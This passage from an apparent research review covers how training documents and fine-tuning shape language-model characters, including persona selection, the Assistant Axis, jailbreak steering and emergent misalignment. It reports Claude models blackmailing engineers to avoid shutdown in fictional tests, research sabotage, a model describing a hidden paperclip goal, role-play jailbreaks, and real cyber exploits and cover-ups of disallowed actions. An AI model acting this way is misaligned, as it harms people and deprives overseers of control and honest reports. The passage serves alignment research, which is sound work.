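After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The comparison was uneven because the copy trained on documents had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens. That copy's own fall from 76.8% is therefore better evidence that the value faded than the comparison is. But in a separate comparison, documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards humans than documents about urban density did, and this difference remained after instruction tuning.

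Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of *Alignment Pretraining* because they trained their model on the documents after instruction tuning. The order of training may matter, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which started from the base model. The amount of text may matter more. They used about 5 million tokens of documents, whereas *Alignment Pretraining* used at least 500 million.

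Persistence also depends on whether later training contradicts the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, gave base models with up to 110 billion parameters documents about an invented world in which AI dispatchers choose crews for trading ships. In one version, good dispatchers follow a charter of rules, even when that costs more. The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter lowered this to 13%.

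The 164 examples did not erase what the model had learned from 190 million tokens of documents. It could still recall the charter's rules and endorsed them in conversation about as often as before. The original examples fitted both motives, but after the team added the new ones, only the profit motive fitted all of them. In the terms used earlier, the model's disposition changed but its knowledge survived, so a model's statements about its values are poor evidence of how it will act.

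The tuning in *Alignment Pretraining* contained little that contradicted the documents about well-behaved AI, which may be why the documents' effects lasted. Documents seem to matter most on questions that later training doesn't settle. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were trained on different documents beforehand. Timing may also matter. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites studies in which the effects of data were more resistant to later fine-tuning when the model was trained on that data earlier.

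### Documents that change distant behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than post-training having accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations, while in the scenarios the model had to act on its own with tools. They think that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model behaved the way pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to behave in a dramatic story.

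Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This may be because tuning tied good behaviour to a particular character, as the persona selection model would predict. But a different name could also make the scenario look more like fiction, so the test does not settle whether tuning had this effect.

The team then tried to change these expectations by training a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. After ordinary chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents, even though the stories did not target blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had less success with stories about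 virtuous AIs, which worked much less well than documents about the kinds of situation they tested.

Training directly on situations like the tests was surprisingly inefficient. About 30 million tokens of examples in which the assistant avoided the unethical option lowered the average misalignment rate on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens. Just 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked equally well, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. A model can therefore have a low misalignment rate in the situations it was trained on and still behave badly elsewhere, as Dubiński and colleagues found with conditional misalignment.

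If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the gap, the harmful pattern had survived tuning and remained active in situations that safety training did not cover. But they inferred this from behaviour, and they acknowledge that they lack a full mechanistic explanation for several of their results. The documents may have weakened the model's old expectations about AI, or left them intact and added a stronger alternative. Measuring persona features before and after training on the documents, and then steering with them, would help distinguish these possibilities.

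## The theory that tuning selects one character among many

The persona experiments suggest that a chat model's usual manner may itself be that of a character the model learned to write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea into a general theory of tuning in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a forum argument requires some representation of the speaker. In their account, post-training then selects one of these, the Assistant, and refines it. If they are right, we can predict most of what a chatbot does from the Assistant's traits, beliefs and goals.

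They don't claim to have invented the idea. One predecessor is the pseudonymous writer janus, whose 2022 essay "Simulators" distinguished a language model from the characters it simulates.

The theory implies something close to suppression of harmful patterns. Tuning makes the Assistant the character most likely to speak in a chat, but the model can still simulate the con men and tyrants it learned from pretraining text, and an unusual prompt or a small amount of bad training data could bring them back. The theory also allows for reorganisation, since refining the Assistant could give it traits that no earlier character had.

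### Training data as evidence about a character

Marks and colleagues suggest asking, of any training example, what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, this idea treats fine-tuning as Bayesian conditioning:

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about what the Assistant is like, x is a prompt and y is the answer in the training data.

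In a toy example, the model starts with a probability of 99% that the Assistant is careful and 1% that it is malicious. A careful programmer leaves an unmentioned security hole in 5% of answers, and a malicious programmer does so in 50%. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so the probability of malice rises from 1% to 9% after one answer, 50% after two and 91% after three. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it about equally often, and the odds would hardly change.

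The theory would explain the results with educational code in GPT-4o and the success of inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. It would also explain why models trained to use archaic names for birds went on to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

Descriptions of the Assistant can also change its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had never trained on examples of Pangolin doing so. Li and colleagues' finding that earlier documents change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning is consistent with this.

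Researchers had already reported many of these results when Marks and colleagues named the theory, so the results are stronger evidence that it can explain surprises than that it can predict them. Nadaf tested similar predictions in Qwen with little success.

### Behaviour borrowed from people and fictional machines

Some of what assistants write is hard to explain as a direct result of post-training. When explaining why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, presents human-like behaviour as the default rather than something developers must work to instil.

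Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the opening words of a thought about hiding its secret goal and had it continue. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so the model probably drew on such stories to portray an evil AI. The result doesn't show that Claude has a hidden plan, because the opening words had already given the Assistant a secret goal.

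Other behaviour doesn't resemble a person's. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that 3 + 5 = 8, answered that this was wrong, and then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues compare such errors to those of a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so gives a character the wrong figure. In their view, the model is still simulating the Assistant, but badly. That may be right, but behaviour alone can hardly test the theory if human-like behaviour counts as support and all other behaviour is attributed to limited ability.

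### Directions for traits and characters

Evidence from inside models is more useful. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in a model's activations for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions, called persona vectors, to the activations produced the trait. System prompts, examples in the conversation and fine-tuning could all shift a model along the same vectors, as we would expect if prompting and training both select a character. Chen and colleagues also broke the vector for evil down into SAE features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. These features were active on pretraining text about those subjects.

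Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. For every role, they averaged the residual stream over the answers in which the model took on the role. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, depending on the model. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters like bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers. Each model's default character lay almost at the consult
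end of this direction, but in the middle part of the range on the others.

Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the roles

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to fully adopt an assigned role. When Qwen was told to play an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer, Alibaba. After steering, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a villainous role. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time.

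### Whether base models have the axis

The theory requires the characters to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues tested this by using the axis to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, towards the Assistant as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then featured more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. They conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

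However, the axis came from the chat versions. The experiment shows that base models respond to it in a related way, but not that they use it themselves when writing about consultants.

In a more conclusive test on Gemma, Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-played answers through the base model and repeated their analysis on its activations. The main directions were nearly identical to the chat model's. The base model therefore distinguishes these characters in much the same way, at least when processing their answers. But a ghost and a consultant also differ in vocabulary and style, which any good language model would detect. Repeating the test with characters that the base model wrote itself would give stronger evidence.

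### Drifting away from the Assistant

Lu and colleagues also measured how firmly tuning holds a model to its character. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI moved them away from it, even without a jailbreak attempt.

The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, although the paper's term, "persona drift", suggests a gradual slide. The user's latest message predicted that position well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but predicted the change since the model's previous reply poorly (R² of 0.10).

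Moving away from the Assistant character does not by itself make a model harmful. Lu and colleagues had models play a role in one turn, then sent a harmful request in the next. The role's distance from the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing demons gave more harmful answers.

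To keep models in character, the team used activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, an activation at position 2 gets 3v added, while one at position 6 stays the same. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The team chose the layers and the threshold using the same kinds of test, so the 60% figure may be somewhat high. Even so, a correction that only restores a typical Assistant position prevents many harmful answers, which supports the view that tuning selects a character without fixing the model to it.

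### Whether anything besides the character has goals

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict everything a chatbot does. At one extreme of the views they describe, the model is an alien agent, which they call a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

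On an intermediate view, post-training creates a simple router that selects which character speaks. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a liar, or it could learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case the system deceives the user, but no character is lying, so a search for a dishonest persona would find nothing.

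Human-like agents other than the Assistant could also be involved. Another character might be playing the Assistant to pursue its own goals, or the model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant eventually starts behaving badly.

Outside the chat format, tuned models mostly write like base models. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a code file. This is evidence against a "shoggoth", an underlying model that pursues its own goals whatever it is writing. But the Assistant's preferences sometimes affect what a tuned model writes even outside the Assistant's turn. In one test, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its task will be a probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model wrote that the coin landed heads 88% of the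 time and tails 1%. Over 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each outcome about even odds.

A strict version of the operating-system view cannot explain this, because the Assistant was not speaking. A looser version can explain it if the Assistant's traits carry over into everything the tuned model writes. Marks and colleagues accept that their observations provide little evidence for choosing between the views.

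### Damage to the characters themselves

According to the theory, bad fine-tuning makes the model more likely to adopt a harmful character but leaves the set of characters it can represent intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that such fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, with secure code as a control. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. In each role, it rated 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5, answering every item ten times. The table shows results for GPT-4o, including a repeat of the experiment with a personality questionnaire.

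| GPT-4o | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings at either end of the scale, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Ratings at either end of the scale, personality questionnaire | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Cases where a character's ratings of one moral item differed by 4 points or more | 0 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 | 109 of 3,000 |

Insecure code made the answers more extreme in all four models. It also made them less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measure repeatability as

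R = 1 / average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings

After fine-tuning on insecure code, R fell by 75% on average, which means the typical spread of a character's answers grew roughly fourfold. After secure code, R fell by 60% on average and the spread grew roughly two and a half times. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The models had not lost general ability, as their accuracy on a broad knowledge test did not detectably fall, and GPT-4o still answered every question correctly in a simple task of looking up numbers in a table.

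"Collapse" may be too strong a word for these results, because the characters did not merge. After tuning on insecure code, their answers became cruder and less stable, but their average answers also differed more from one another, by 70% on average across the four models. Two characters that rated an item 2 and 3 before tuning might choose 0 and 5 afterwards.

Costa and Vicente also looked inside one of the Qwen models, using the activations for 1,000 character prompts. If λᵢ is the variance of these activations along direction i, the effective number of directions is

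PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with equal variance give a participation ratio (PR) of 4. If one has a variance of 7 and the other three have 1 each, PR falls to 100/52, or about 1.9. Shifting every character equally towards villainy would leave PR unchanged. Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered PR at the final layer by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point. Each condition had a single training run, and no intervention tested whether the lower PR affects behaviour.

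Comparing the tuned models with the original models playing toxic characters challenges the theory more directly. The original models rated care and fairness lower when they played these characters. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated these values highly, along with nearly everything else. This suggests that they had not simply adopted one of these characters. However, a manipulative villain might also claim to care about fairness, so tuning could still have selected a different malicious character.

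Costa and Vicente acknowledge that selection and damage can occur together. They suggest training a model on harmful data while keeping its role-played answers unchanged. If the Assistant still became malicious, emergent misalignment would not require damage to the other characters.

### Long reinforcement learning and narrow lessons

The theory could also become less accurate as developers do more reinforcement learning. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so goal-directed behaviour need not come from a character. Marks and colleagues expect tuning to reuse characters because that is an easy way to fit most post-training data, but they accept that much longer training could teach a model new kinds of agency. Their impression is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training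 grew substantially, though they offer no measurements.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives some reason to doubt the theory. The researchers trained a model on the documents about misbehaving AI from *Alignment Pretraining*. The model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. Whether the documents described good or bad AI made little difference in more realistic chat and agent tests. Tice and colleagues had found lasting effects after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the reasoning training may explain the difference, though the models and tests also differed. A defender of the theory could reply that long training supplies far more evidence about the Assistant than a set of documents does. Even then, the character a model learns from documents would matter less in the models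 that developers train longest.

Lindsey, one of the theory's three authors, who also worked on the Assistant Axis, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). The update also mentions cyber exploits by Claude and other AI systems against real people and systems, as well as attempts to cover up disallowed actions.

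If one character governed everything Claude does, improving that character should improve Claude's behaviour widely. Narrow effects could mean that the model simulates a somewhat different character when it works with tools than when it advises a user. They could also mean that training attached good behaviour to particular kinds of prompt without changing any character. Anthropic's earlier success with teaching the reasons for good behaviour fits the theory, since reasons reveal more about a character than actions do, but it doesn't rule out this second explanation.

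### Observations that would count against the theory

The clearest test would be to repeat the comparison between insecure code and its educational version in many models, with predictions fixed in advance. If both datasets made models equally malicious in every context, the author's implied character could not be the cause. So far, the results support the theory in GPT-4o but not in Qwen.

Goals that stay the same when the character changes would be a more serious problem. Researchers could repeat the coin-flip test in a story narrated by a poisoner, who should hope for tails. If the model still favoured heads, the Assistant's preferences would be influencing a character who doesn't share them. If the model kept pursuing the same goal under many different narrators, and neither they nor the Assistant would have that goal, something other than a character would probably be pursuing it.

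Researchers could also look for harmful behaviour that depends on features the base model lacks. Marks and colleagues warn that the existing evidence may be biased, because features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. Researchers who studied only features with clear meanings would then keep finding familiar characters, even if tuning had also created something else.

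The most demanding test of this theory would be to pretrain a model on text with as few villains as possible, human or artificial, and then fine-tune it on bad advice. If it became as broadly malicious as a model pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tuned the same way, the fine-tuning could hardly have selected a villain character learned in pretraining.
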